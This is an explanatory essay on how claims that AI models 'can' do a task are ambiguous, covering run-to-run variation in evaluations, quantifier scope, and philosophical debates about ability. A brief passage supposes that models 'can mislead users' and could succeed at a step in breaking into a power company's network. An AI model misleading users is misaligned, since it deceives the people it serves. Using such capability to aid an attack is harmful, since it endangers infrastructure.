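# Scope ambiguity in claims about what AI models can do, and how reporting conventions resolve it

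## Claims that a model can do a task, and what they leave open

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can perform some task or kind of task, such as "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" or "the model can solve these problems". Linguists and philosophers call "can" and "is able to" ability modals when they are used this way. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give all such sentences the form "model M is able to do X". Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a sentence of that form is true, because one means that the model did X once and the other that it does X nearly every time. Such disagreements come partly from scope, the linguists' term for the part of a sentence's meaning that a word such as "every", "some" or "can" applies to, and partly from details that the sentence omits.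 Both matter mainly because a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Why results differ from one attempt to the next

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A parameter called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, two people who type the same question often get different answers.

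A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of the steps can change a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This can change the scores slightly, which is sometimes enough to put a different token on top. The company's engineers asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".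 When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out the same, though they took longer to generate.

Small differences in a model's output grow when it works as an agent, that is, in a loop where it runs a command with a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. The tools can also add variation, for example through timing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for the solutions. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% all five times.

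How much results vary between runs depends heavily on the model and the tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero had different outcomes on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports repeated runs on four scientific tasks. For 42% of the pairs of agent configuration and task, some runs finished and others did not, and more than half of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the same score on all five attempts at 48 of 50 desktop-computer tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026). Results vary little when tasks are well within a model's ability, and presumably also when they are far beyond it. The variation should therefore be greatest in between, where people are also most likely to argue about what a model can do.

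### Task, attempt, setting, benchmark

A task is one specific problem or assignment with a criterion for success, such as repairing a program so that certain tests pass. An attempt is one run of a model on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "task" but calls an attempt a "trial", and other papers use "sample" or "rollout".

The setting is everything the tester holds fixed around the model during an attempt: the prompt, the tools, the sampling method, and the limits on time and tokens. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, divides the setting in two in its official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). "Task settings" cover how a test presents a problem and how the model may go about solving it. "Inference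 settings" cover how the model generates its output, such as the temperature or the amount of reasoning. Harding and Sharadin use the term "background conditions" and give a human example. Someone testing whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries has to decide how good the light is, how long he may look, and whether he may pick the vases up.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks the model solves, often with one attempt at each.

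A model attempting a given task in a given setting has some probability p of succeeding on one attempt. This probability depends on both the task and the model. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Testers can only estimate p from counts of successes, and estimates from few attempts are rough. If attempts are independent, a model with p = 0.9 succeeds five times out of five about 59% of the time, and a model with p = 0.2 fails all five attempts about 33% of the time.

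### Quantifiers and scope

Quantifiers are words such as "some", "every", "most" and "no". Logicians treat them as relations between two sets, an idea already implicit in Aristotle according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*. "Some attempts succeeded" is true if the set of attempts and the set of successes overlap. "Every attempt succeeded" is true if the set of attempts lies inside the set of successes, and "most attempts succeeded" is true if more attempts are in the set of successes than outside it.

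A sentence with two quantifiers can have two meanings, depending on which quantifier applies to the other. In a handbook chapter on scope, the linguist Chris Barker gives the example "A man ate every cookie". If "a man" takes the wider scope, one man ate all the cookies. If "every cookie" does, each cookie was eaten by a man, possibly a different one each time. The first reading entails the second, as Barker points out, but the second does not entail the first.

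Reports of test results can also have an ambiguous scope. Suppose a tester runs a model on a set of tasks in several rounds, with one attempt at each task per round, and reports that "a round solved every task". This may mean that the model solved all the tasks in a single round, or only that it solved each task in at least one round. The second is a much weaker result, because it can be true even if the model never solved all the tasks in the same round.

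In ordinary conversation, context usually resolves scope ambiguity. LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities* includes a real example, "All social features are not working", where the context makes clear that none of the features work. But headlines and sales presentations often repeat a capability claim without its context, leaving the test protocol in an appendix.

### Four tasks, five attempts each

Suppose that a tester gives a model four tasks and five attempts at each, all in the same setting, with these results:

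| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 |
| B | 3 of 5 |
| C | 1 of 5 |
| D | 0 of 5 |

Can the model do these tasks? The answer depends on what the sentence requires, and it also shifts with the tasks that "these" picks out:

| What "the model can do these tasks" requires | A, B, C and D | A, B and C | A and B | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success on some task | true | true | true | true |
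| One success on every task | false | true | true | true |
| Success on most attempts, all tasks pooled | false (9 of 20) | true (9 of 15) | true (8 of 10) | true (5 of 5) |
| Success on most attempts at every task | false | false | true | true |
| Success on every attempt at every task | false | false | false | true |

Over all four tasks, the claim is true only on the weakest reading, which a single success on A satisfies. Without task D in the set, the model has solved every task at least once, and has succeeded on most attempts if the tester pools them across tasks. Yet it failed four times out of five on C. "It succeeds most of the time" is therefore also ambiguous, because pooling lets successes on an easy task make up for failures on a hard one.

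The reading in the bottom row entails all the others. If a listener takes a claim in that sense when the speaker meant one success per task, the listener forms a false belief from a true statement. But the readings cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Over A, B and D, the model succeeds on 8 of 15 attempts, a majority, but never solves D, so success on most attempts does not imply one success per task.

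Real results show the same pattern. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent with the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases, which paired 16 programming scenarios with both a neutral and a rude simulated user. The agent passed the automated checks at least once on 31 cases (97%), in most runs on 23 (72%) and in all five runs on 15 (47%), so one set of results gives three different pass rates. Podivilov and colleagues deliberately chose a mid-range model to expose this variation, and a stronger model might well show a narrower spread. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators that how they combine several attempts at one item affects what they are measuring, and asks them to document their method.

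### What a claim can leave open

The example fixes the setting and gives no date, so it shows only part of the problem. A capability claim can leave four things open: attempts, tasks, settings and time. It may require success on at least one attempt, on most attempts or on every attempt. Measures such as pass@k and pass^k make this choice explicit, and philosophers disagree about whether one success is enough for an ability. "These tasks" may mean some, most or all of the tasks in the test, or the whole kind of task that the test samples. The claim may concern the model with the prompt and tools people ordinarily give it, or with the best setup anyone has found or could find. It may also leave out how long the tasks are, how much time the model may take, and when the claim was true.

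### Who relies on such claims

People who use evaluation reports need different information from a claim that a model "can" do a task. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on its draft guidance for benchmark tests and named business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of these reports. A later notice, in August (NIST, 2026), added researchers. Harding and Sharadin's list also includes regulators, policymakers and activists.

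A company that buys an agent to process expense claims will run it on every claim that comes in. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A buyer who saw only the good run would expect a product that nearly works. Most buyers need "the model can do this task" to mean that it succeeds in most or all attempts at their own tasks, in the setting where they will use it. But if staff or automated tests can cheaply recognise a right answer, a tool that succeeds once in five attempts may still pay for itself.

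If researchers want to know whether a model can do a task at all, one genuine success settles it. Anthropic's guide describes tests that initially address the question "Can we do this at all?" and, once the agent passes nearly all of them, "Can we still do this reliably?" Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score from a single run of a whole benchmark could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and they say that most papers report just one run. If a new agent scores two or three points higher than its predecessor, the claim that it can solve more problems may therefore reflect a lucky run.

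A low success rate can alarm a regulator. Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, we may be concerned if the model does it in any situation, so the degree of reliability to ask for depends on the capability. One success in five on task C would be a poor reason to buy the model. But if C were a step in breaking into a power company's network, the same result would be reason for concern, provided that the attacker can tell a success from a failure and can keep trying after a few failures. The Network's guidance makes a similar distinction when it recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Regulators also need results that others can check, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.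 A second laboratory that gives the model one attempt at C will most likely see it fail, and can confirm the first laboratory's finding only if both report how many attempts they gave the model.

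## How "can" combines with "every", "some" and "or"

Linguists usually analyze "can" as a quantifier over possible situations, while "every" and "some" quantify over things such as tasks or attempts. "The model can solve every problem" therefore contains two quantifiers, and their order may matter, as it does in "A man ate every cookie".

### "Can" as "in some possible situation"

The analysis goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977). "S can do X" is true if S does X in at least one possible situation that agrees with the actual one on certain facts. Logicians call such situations accessible, and write ◇p for "p is true in some accessible situation". "Hydrangeas can grow here", one of Kratzer's examples, is true if hydrangeas grow here in some possible situation with the actual soil and climate. "Must"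 requires truth in every accessible situation. Schwarz's *Ability and possibility* (2020) defends the analysis partly because it gives one meaning to the "can" of ability, the "can" of permission ("Can I leave now?") and the "can" of "It can take years to earn someone's trust".

Context determines which facts stay fixed. Lewis, quoted in Mandelkern's (2024) handout for a seminar on ability, *Week 1*, observes that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he can, since his larynx and nervous system allow it. He can't speak it in the sense that an interpreter needs to, because he has had no training. Similarly, a model may be able to multiply two 30-digit numbers if only its weights stay fixed, since someone could give it a calculator, but not if its lack of a calculator stays fixed too.

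Kratzer later ranked the accessible situations by how well they meet some norm, goal or standard, so that "can" ranges only over the best of them. This explains why a parent's statement "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children" can be true even though nothing physically stops the parent from leaving.

### Six problems in one sitting

Suppose that a contest has six problems and a model solves each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If "can" requires only that success is possible, each problem is one that the model can solve. The probability that it solves all six in one sitting is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%, and few people would say that a model with those odds can do so.

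It is tempting to put the difference down to scope alone. In "each problem is one that the model can solve", "each" takes scope over "can": for every problem there is a possible situation in which the model solves it, perhaps a different situation each time. In "the model can solve all six in one sitting", "can" takes scope over "all": there is a single possible situation in which the model solves the lot. But one chance in 64 is still a possibility, so such a situation exists, and on the bare analysis both sentences are true. Their truth values come apart only if "can" requires a certain chance of success:

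| Claim about one sitting | Probability | "Can" = it is possible | "Can" = at least 0.5 | "Can" = at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem is one that the model can solve | 0.5 for each | true | true | false |
| The model can solve all six | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 | true | false | false |
| There is a particular problem that the model can solve | 0.5 for each | true | true | false |
| The model can solve some problem or other | 63/64 ≈ 0.984 | true | true | true |

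With a threshold of 0.5, the order of "can" and "every" matters. With a threshold of 0.95, the order of "can" and "some" does.

The model would need a success probability of about 0.89 on each problem to have an even chance of full marks. The result also depends on assuming independence. A model that solves all six problems in half its sittings and none in the other half has the same success probability of 0.5 per problem, but gets full marks half the time. A model that solves a random three problems in every sitting also has that probability per problem, but never gets full marks.

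Even if "can" means only that something is possible, its order relative to "every" matters when the tasks share a limited resource. If each problem takes at least 30,000 tokens and the sitting allows 100,000, the model can solve any one of the six problems, but it cannot solve more than three in one sitting.

### A particular open problem, or some open problem or other

"The model can solve an open problem" may be about one particular problem, which the speaker could name. Philosophers call this the de re reading (Latin for "about the thing"). On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), the sentence means that the model can solve some open problem or other. Suppose that a laboratory has a list of 1,000 open problems and that its model has a 1% chance of solving each, independently. The model will almost certainly solve at least one, since the chance that it solves none is about 0.004%,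 but nobody can name in advance a problem that it is likely to solve. The model is therefore good enough for a laboratory that wants any result, but of little use to a mathematician who wants one particular problem solved.

As in the contest, the two readings differ only if "can" requires more than possibility. If the model solves some problem on the list in a possible situation, then there is a particular problem on the list that it solves in a possible situation.

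The word "open" adds a complication, because a problem stops being open once the model has solved it. "Open" therefore has to describe the problem's status in the actual world, even when the speaker has no particular problem in mind. Linguists recognise this third reading, and *Agential Free Choice* (Fusco, 2020) illustrates it with "Mary wants a friend of mine to win". This is true if Mary hopes that one of three shaggy contestants will win, has no favourite among them, and does not know that they are my friends.

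The bare analysis has trouble with descriptions that pick out different things in different situations. Kaufmann (2026), in *Perspectives on possibility modals*, uses a puzzle in which floodwater threatens ten miners. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, we do not know which, and we have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. We can block A, and we can block B. But "We can block the shaft they are in" seems false, even though there are possible situations in which we happen to block the right one. A multiple-choice test has the same structure. A model with no information about the subject can output A, B, C or D, one of which is correct, but we would not say that the model can give the correct answer.

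Kaufmann solves this by sorting the accessible situations into groups according to what the agent chooses to do. "S can do X" is then true if S does X in every situation in at least one of the groups. Whichever shaft we choose to block, the miners may be in the other, so neither choice guarantees that we block the right one. When nobody's choices are at issue, each group contains a single situation, and the analysis reduces to the standard one.

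### Kenny's cards and darts

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that ability cannot be analysed in terms of possible situations. He said that, given a pack of cards, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, but he could not pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Similarly, a darts player may be sure of hitting the board but not of hitting its top half on command, or its bottom half.

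On the standard analysis, "you can draw a red or black card" cannot be true if "you can draw a red card" and "you can draw a black card" are both false. The first sentence is true only if you draw a red or black card in some accessible situation. The card in that situation is either red or black, so at least one of the other two sentences is true. In general, ◇(p or q) entails ◇p or ◇q, a principle logicians call distribution over disjunction. It holds whichever facts we keep fixed when deciding which situations are accessible.

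"Some" works like a long "or", because solving some problem in the contest means solving the first, or the second, or the third, and so on. With a threshold of 0.95, the six-problem model is therefore like Kenny's case, since it can solve one problem or another but there is no particular problem that it can solve.

Many of the replies add a second layer to "can", as Kaufmann does. *Abilities and success* (Boylan 2019) puts several earlier proposals into one form, in which S can do X if some action available to S leads to X in every situation the action might bring about. Drawing any card guarantees a red or black card, but no available action guarantees a red one. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) uses a conditional instead, so "John can swim across the river" is true if John has some practically available action such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across.

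In *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, Willer keeps "can" as an existential quantifier over the actions available to an agent. An action is available only if the agent understands well enough how to bring about the outcome. Mary may know how to hit the board without knowing how to hit either half. Willer points out that the puzzle disappears if we talk about the dart instead. Nobody would accept "The dart can hit the board" while denying both that it can hit the top half and that it can hit the bottom half.

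Fusco traces the puzzle to imprecision. A player might throw a dart at a long row of tiles, marked in order with whole numbers, and always land within a fixed number of tiles of the one she aims at. If that margin of error is one tile or more, she can guarantee neither an even number nor an odd one, although the dart is bound to land on one or the other. But she can guarantee a positive number even with a margin of 100, by aiming at tile 101. Which outcomes she can bring about therefore depends on how finely we divide them relative to her precision.

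Schwarz thinks "can" is ambiguous and Kenny's argument works on only one of its readings. Maisy, who does not know the combination to a safe, can open it "effectively", because she can dial the right digits, but not "transparently", because she does not know which digits those are. The effective reading obeys distribution. You can effectively draw a red card because you can draw a card that is in fact red. The transparent reading does not obey distribution, because deciding to draw a card gives you reason to believe that it will be red or black, but not that it will be red. Schwarz thinks we hear "You can draw a red card" transparently because the effective reading is too obvious to be worth saying, and admits that such sentences seem truer the longer one thinks about them.

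According to Nouwen's *Free choice and distribution over disjunction* (2018), distribution also holds where nobody succeeds by accident. A fishing rod does not stay upright on someone's nose by luck. Any way of holding it either reliably works or reliably fails, so a person who can balance it on their nose or chin either can balance it on their nose or can balance it on their chin. Because a model's output varies between attempts, it meets Nouwen's condition only on tasks at which it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Difficult mathematics may not be such a task, even though nobody writes a ten-page proof by accident.

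### One of several proofs

Suppose a theorem has three known proofs, one by induction, one by counting and one from geometry. A tester asks a model 100 times to prove the theorem, without mentioning a method. The model gives a correct proof 97 times, using induction in 40, counting in 35 and geometry in 22. The tester can rely on the model to prove the theorem, but not to produce any particular one of the three proofs.

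This doesn't yet show that the model can't prove the theorem by induction, because nobody asked it to. Kenny's examples concern what a person can do "on request", and the tester's prompt was like a request for any card. If the tester asks for induction and gets a correct induction proof 95 times out of 100, the model can do that too, and the earlier 40% reflected only which method it happened to use. If the figure stays near 40%, the model resembles the darts player. The difference matters to a teacher who needs an example of induction for a class, but not to a customer whose software accepts any valid proof.

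Willer's account seems to require us to decide whether a model is an agent like Mary or more like her dart. Perhaps we can avoid the question by looking at the user's choices instead. On an analysis like Kaufmann's, the groups would correspond to the prompts the user could write, and the model can prove the theorem by induction if there is a prompt that reliably gets such a proof. *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* (Santorio 2025) also does not rely on agency. It keeps the standard meaning of "can" but holds that "can" presupposes, roughly, that some state of the subject is causally sufficient for the result.

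Kenny's pattern is easy to miss because the sentence that hides it usually has no "or". If a company announced that its model "can prove the theorem by induction or by counting", readers would assume that they could choose either proof. Linguists call this the free choice effect. "We can speak Dutch or French with each other", one of Willer's examples, suggests that both languages are available. Nouwen finds that the effect doesn't always appear with abilities, and notes that "Oscar can walk or talk" is an odd way to say that a child can do both. But Willer accepts that someone who hears "Mary can hit the top or bottom of the board" will normally assume that she has both skills.

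### The "can" of "lions can be dangerous"

"Lions can be dangerous" means that some lions are dangerous or that lions sometimes are, not that lions have a skill. Barbet and de Saussure (2012), in *Sporadic aspect as a pragmatic enrichment of dynamic root modality*, call this the sporadic reading of "can". "Models can invent citations" normally has this reading too, and leaves open whether some models invent them or models in general sometimes do.

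This "can" differs from the "can" of ability in several ways. Replacing it with "is able to" turns a normal sentence like "She can be very unkind at times" into the odd "She's able to be very unkind at times". It also requires actual cases. Barbet and de Saussure cite the linguist Robin Lakoff's observation that "Football players can be sex maniacs" is false if no football player has ever been one, whereas the same sentence with "may" could still be true. The sporadic reading also disappears under negation, since "Welshmen can't be tall" does not mean merely that some Welshmen are short.

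Barbet and de Saussure explain the reading by listeners' expectation that a statement is worth making. Anyone could in principle be tall, so "Welshmen can be tall" would be pointless if it stated only a possibility, and the listener infers that a fair number of Welshmen are tall. Any system that writes text could likewise produce a false citation, so a reader of "models can invent citations" infers that it happens often enough to worry about, even though one confirmed case would be enough to make the sentence strictly true.

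Some claims about models can describe either a skill or an occurrence. For example, "Models can mislead users" may mean that models have the skill to mislead users or that they sometimes do mislead them. A tester could check for the skill by instructing a model to persuade people of something false, but evidence that models do mislead users would have to come from ordinary use. A model might have the skill and never use it, or lack the skill and still mislead people by making mistakes.

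### Scope, unstated domain or vague threshold?

People may disagree about a capability claim because its scope is ambiguous, because it does not say which tasks or circumstances it covers (an unstated domain), or because it does not say how often the model has to succeed (a vague threshold).

The test for scope ambiguity is to write the sentence out twice, with the same quantifiers in opposite orders, and look for a set of results that would make one version true and the other false. The tasks, the setting and the required chance of success stay the same in both versions. "The model can solve all six problems" passes the test, as the contest showed. People may argue about "The model can solve this problem", but it fails the test because "can" has no other quantifier to change places with. Schwarz makes a similar argument about "Maisy can open the safe", which has a true reading and a false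 one but contains no description that could take wider scope, so scope cannot be the general explanation for such ambiguities.

Readers can test for an unstated domain by adding a phrase that specifies what the claim covers, such as "with a calculator" or "of the problems in this test". If the two sides then agree about each completed sentence, they had different domains in mind. Lewis would presumably have agreed with his critics that he could speak Finnish given his larynx but not given his education.

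If people still disagree once the order and the domain are clear, the likely cause is a vague threshold. We can test for this by imagining a series of models that solve a problem 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 times in 100 attempts, and asking at what number "can solve it" becomes true. If no step seems to make the difference, the threshold is vague. Schwarz makes a related point about "Charley can play the piano". Charley could get sounds out of a piano before the first lesson, but "can play" usually means playing reasonably well, and how well depends on the conversation.

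| Claim | Two readings | Source of the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| "With the right prompt, the model can do every task" | One prompt works for all the tasks; each task has a prompt that works | Scope |
| "The model can multiply 30-digit numbers" | With a calculator; without one | Unstated domain |
| "The model can fill in tax returns" | The returns in the test; tax returns in general | Unstated domain |
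| "The model can prove this theorem" | In a few attempts out of ten; in nearly all | Vague threshold |
| "Models can mislead users" | They have the skill; it sometimes happens | Two uses of "can" |

By these tests, the most common dispute, over whether a model that solved a problem once "can" solve it, is about a threshold and not about scope. If "can" meant bare possibility, the threshold would be sharp but very low, because software that samples from a model normally gives every token some chance, however small, unless it is set to exclude the unlikely ones. The model could then write any text that fits within its length limit, including a proof of every theorem that has one short enough to fit.

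Schwarz (2021), in *Ability, control, and chance*, considers a program that takes a text and outputs a random string of symbols. Schwarz's account suggests that this program can translate *War and Peace* into English, but Schwarz is reluctant to accept this, remarking that "the probabilities seem to matter". There is no agreed success rate in ordinary usage at which it becomes true that a program "can" translate the novel.

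## Whether one success is enough for an ability

Perhaps we don't need to agree on a success rate for "can" once somebody has done the thing. Many people find it obvious that if you did something, you were able to do it, and philosophers call this principle Success. If it holds, a darts player who hits a single bullseye was able to hit it, however badly she usually plays.

### Two arguments for the principle

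In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan imagines a terrible darts player who struggles even to hit the board and then hits the bullseye by a fluke. The player can then argue, "I hit the bullseye on that throw. So, I was able to." Anyone who knows about the hit seems forced to agree. The philosopher J. L. Austin held that ordinary English works this way, so a golfer who sinks a putt has the ability to sink it.

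The other argument starts from a sentence that sounds absurd, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." It has four steps:

1. If a player can't hit the bullseye on this throw, she won't.
2. She will hit it.
3. So it is not true that she can't.
4. So she can.

Step 1 explains the absurdity, and step 3 follows from the first two by ordinary logic. Step 4 needs the further assumption that "she can hit it" is either true or false. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore either reject step 1 and explain the absurd sentence another way, or accept that some claims about ability are neither true nor false.

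### Kenny's darts player

Kenny denied that one success is enough for an ability. He wrote that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and be unable to repeat it, because he does not have the ability. Kenny also confessed that he could not spell "seize". He never knew whether it was an exception to the "i before e" rule, so he guessed, and was right half the time. He regarded each correct guess as spelling the word correctly without being able to spell it.

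Boylan adds a case about a single throw by a darts player who always hits the board but has little control over where. If the board is divided into a million tiny numbered regions, the next dart will land in one of them, say region 412,067. If success entails ability, the player can hit region 412,067 on this throw, and the same reasoning applies wherever else the dart might land. Before throwing, she could therefore truthfully say that there is a particular region she can hit, which would be an incredible boast.

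### One throw, or throws in general

Mandelkern (2024) points out in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that Kenny's example of the hopeless player conflates whether the player can hit the bullseye in general (generic ability) with whether he was able to hit it on that throw (specific ability). Nobody thinks that one bullseye proves a generic ability, so the serious dispute is about specific ability.

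A person can also have the general ability without the specific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but can't serve now.

Mandelkern and colleagues define generic ability in terms of specific ability. George can make great ratatouille if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, where he has the ingredients and a kitchen, he is able to make it there and then. That proportion may be low. People accept "Rats carry bubonic plague" although few rats do, and they accept that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult shot even if he misses it half the time. So even a claim about generic ability need not mean that the person nearly always succeeds.

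### In some situation, or in every situation

On the standard analysis, which philosophers also call the existential analysis, a person can do something if she does it in at least one accessible situation. This makes the principle true automatically, because the actual situation is always accessible. But it also makes an ability very easy to have. The hopeless player might have hit the bull on any of his throws, so on this analysis he was able to hit it each time, even when he missed the board.

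Mandelkern and colleagues object to the existential analysis with the case of Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick. At a crucial point in her parent's game, she shouts that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. The analysis makes her boast clearly true, because a bullseye is physically possible. Considering only normal situations might exclude lucky throws, but it would also exclude many abnormal things that people can do. Susie can say "The world is everything that is the case", although a small child saying this would be at least as strange as one hitting a bullseye.

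Judgements about the boast are not very stable. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan called it clearly false in *I Believe I Can φ*, an early version of their theory, but neither clearly true nor clearly false in the later paper.

On the universal analysis, a person can do something only if she does it in every relevant situation, so the hopeless player can't hit the bullseye even though he hit it once. This analysis fails for negated claims. "Smith can't hit the bullseye" would be true of an expert who misses in a single relevant situation. And "Ginger cannot not eat another cookie" would mean only that she eats one in some relevant situation, when it actually means that she will eat one whatever she does.

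### What would happen if she tried

David Hume and G. E. Moore inspired a different approach, the simple conditional analysis, on which a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. This fits Susie's case, since "If Susie tried to hit the bullseye, she would" is as doubtful as her boast, while "If Susie tried to say that sentence, she would" is clearly true. When the hopeless player tries to hit the bullseye and does, both halves of the conditional are true, which makes the whole true on most theories of conditionals. The analysis therefore implies that he was able to hit the bullseye on that throw, but not on the throws when he tried and missed.

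This is too strict for skilled people. If a good golfer misses an easy putt, we would still say she was able to make it. Defenders can reply that she had the general ability to make it but not the specific ability on that occasion. They have more difficulty with things that people can do only without trying. Someone may be able to breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if they tried to, they would concentrate on their breathing and it would become abnormal.

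The best-known objection comes from Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer. Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, since he would try only if the aversion had weakened. As things are, he can't bring himself to try, so he can't take one. The conditional describes what would follow an attempt and leaves out whether the person is able to make one.

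The act conditional analysis of Mandelkern and colleagues requires only that some practically available action would lead to the result if the person tried it. On this analysis, David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper. An action usually counts as available if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing the thing, or of not doing it. This normally requires some knowledge. Suppose one of 100 buttons wins a prize and Lizzie does not know which. We hesitate to say she can win, because she has no reason to choose the winning button. But a bystander who knows which button wins can truly say, "She can win; she just has to push the seventh button." Mandelkern and colleagues call the first reading subjective and the second objective.

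Mandelkern and colleagues answer Lehrer's objection by saying that taking a sweet is not available to someone with such a phobia, who could not reasonably decide to do it. But people can have a phobia without knowing it. A man might sensibly decide to take a sweet and only then discover that he can't make himself reach for it. Taking one was available to him by this definition, and he would have taken one if he had tried, so the analysis wrongly implies that he could. Adding that he must be able to try would help, but it would make the conditional redundant. In this kind of theory, trying is the action itself under another description, not a separate mental event that comes before it, so an account of being able to try would already be an account of being able to act. Mandelkern and colleagues say that they are not offering a reductive definition of ability, but this does not solve the case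 of the man who is unaware of his phobia.

The act conditional analysis also implies that the hopeless player who hits a lucky bullseye was able to hit it on that throw, because once a person has tried an action, it almost always counts as having been available to them. Before the throw, it was not determinately true that he could hit the bullseye.

### Neither able nor unable

Boylan accepts that "can't" entails "won't" but denies that "she can hit the bullseye" must be true or false, because the future is open in a way that the past is not. A darts player can hit the bullseye on this throw if one of her options settles that she will. Alice has mastered a shot that always works, so she can. Every throw open to Carol misses the board, so she can't. Some of the throws open to Billy are sure to miss and the rest might or might not hit, so "Billy can hit the bullseye" is indeterminate.

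If Billy then hits it, the past is settled and "Billy was able to hit it" is true. The principle therefore holds for the past. It is not strictly valid for the future, because a statement about what someone will do can be true while the corresponding statement about what they can do is indeterminate, though never false.

The evidence from the past tense may be weaker than it looks. Kendrick (2025), in *Ability Modals and Homogeneity*, suggests that "I was able to hit it" sounds right after a fluke because it can mean "I managed to hit it", which follows from "I hit it". French and Hindi have one verb form for completed events and another for continuing states, and only the first has to mean "managed to". Mandelkern and colleagues note that "Susie was able to make the bullseye" can be read as false even if she hits one by chance, and that this reading is easiest to hear with the form for continuing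 states.

Santorio also leaves room for a middle status, but for a different reason. If Ava is an expert, her intention to throw is enough to produce a hit, as long as no sudden gust of wind or push interferes. Ben is a beginner, so whether he hits also depends on chance. "Ben is able to hit the target" presupposes that some state of Ben would be enough to produce the hit. He has no such state, so the sentence is neither true nor false, even if he gets a lucky hit. "Ben is unable to hit it" is true only if there is no accessible situation in which he hits it, so it still entails that he won't.

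Some speakers seem to want a middle answer. Kendrick describes a player who hits the bullseye one time in ten, and reports that many people are unwilling to call him either able or unable to hit it. Kendrick compares this with "The professors went to lunch" when only half of them went. People tend to answer "Well, some of them did" instead of "True" or "False". But a reviewer of Kendrick's paper was happy to call the player able.

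### Success in enough situations

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defends what she calls the success view, on which a person can do something if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations where she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. A person's track record, the proportion of her actual attempts that succeeded, is only evidence of this rate. Someone who has thrown one dart in her life and hit the bullseye has a perfect track record but may have a very low modal success rate.

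Context determines which situations are relevant and in what proportion of them a person must succeed to have an ability. For a general ability, we hold fixed mainly the person's stable features, such as her training. For a specific ability, we also hold fixed her present circumstances. A darts player who would hit the bullseye in one situation out of 1,000 falls below any threshold people would normally apply, so his lucky hit was not an exercise of an ability.

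The success view gives the right result for people who can't try. Jaster's example is Betty, who is in a coma. She would raise her arm if she intended to, because she would then be awake. But if we hold the coma fixed, there are no situations in which she intends to raise her arm. Her success rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined and so not high enough. The view also gives the right result for the man who doesn't know about his phobia, since he could presumably intend to take a sweet but would then fail.

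Jaster's view also allows for degrees of ability, which depend on both reliability and quality. In a simple model, the overall rate is (m × R) + (n × A), where R is the proportion of situations in which the person performs the action at all and A is the average quality of the performance, with failures counting as 0. The weights m and n depend on what matters in the context. Suppose Clara always gets through a piano piece but plays it poorly, scoring 0.3 out of 1, while Felix breaks down half the time and otherwise plays perfectly. Clara has R = 1 and A = 0.3, and Felix has 0.5 for both. If only reliability counts, Clara is the better pianist, by 1 to 0.5. If only quality counts, Felix is better, by 0.5 to 0.3. With both weights set to 1, Clara scores higher, by 1.3 to 1.

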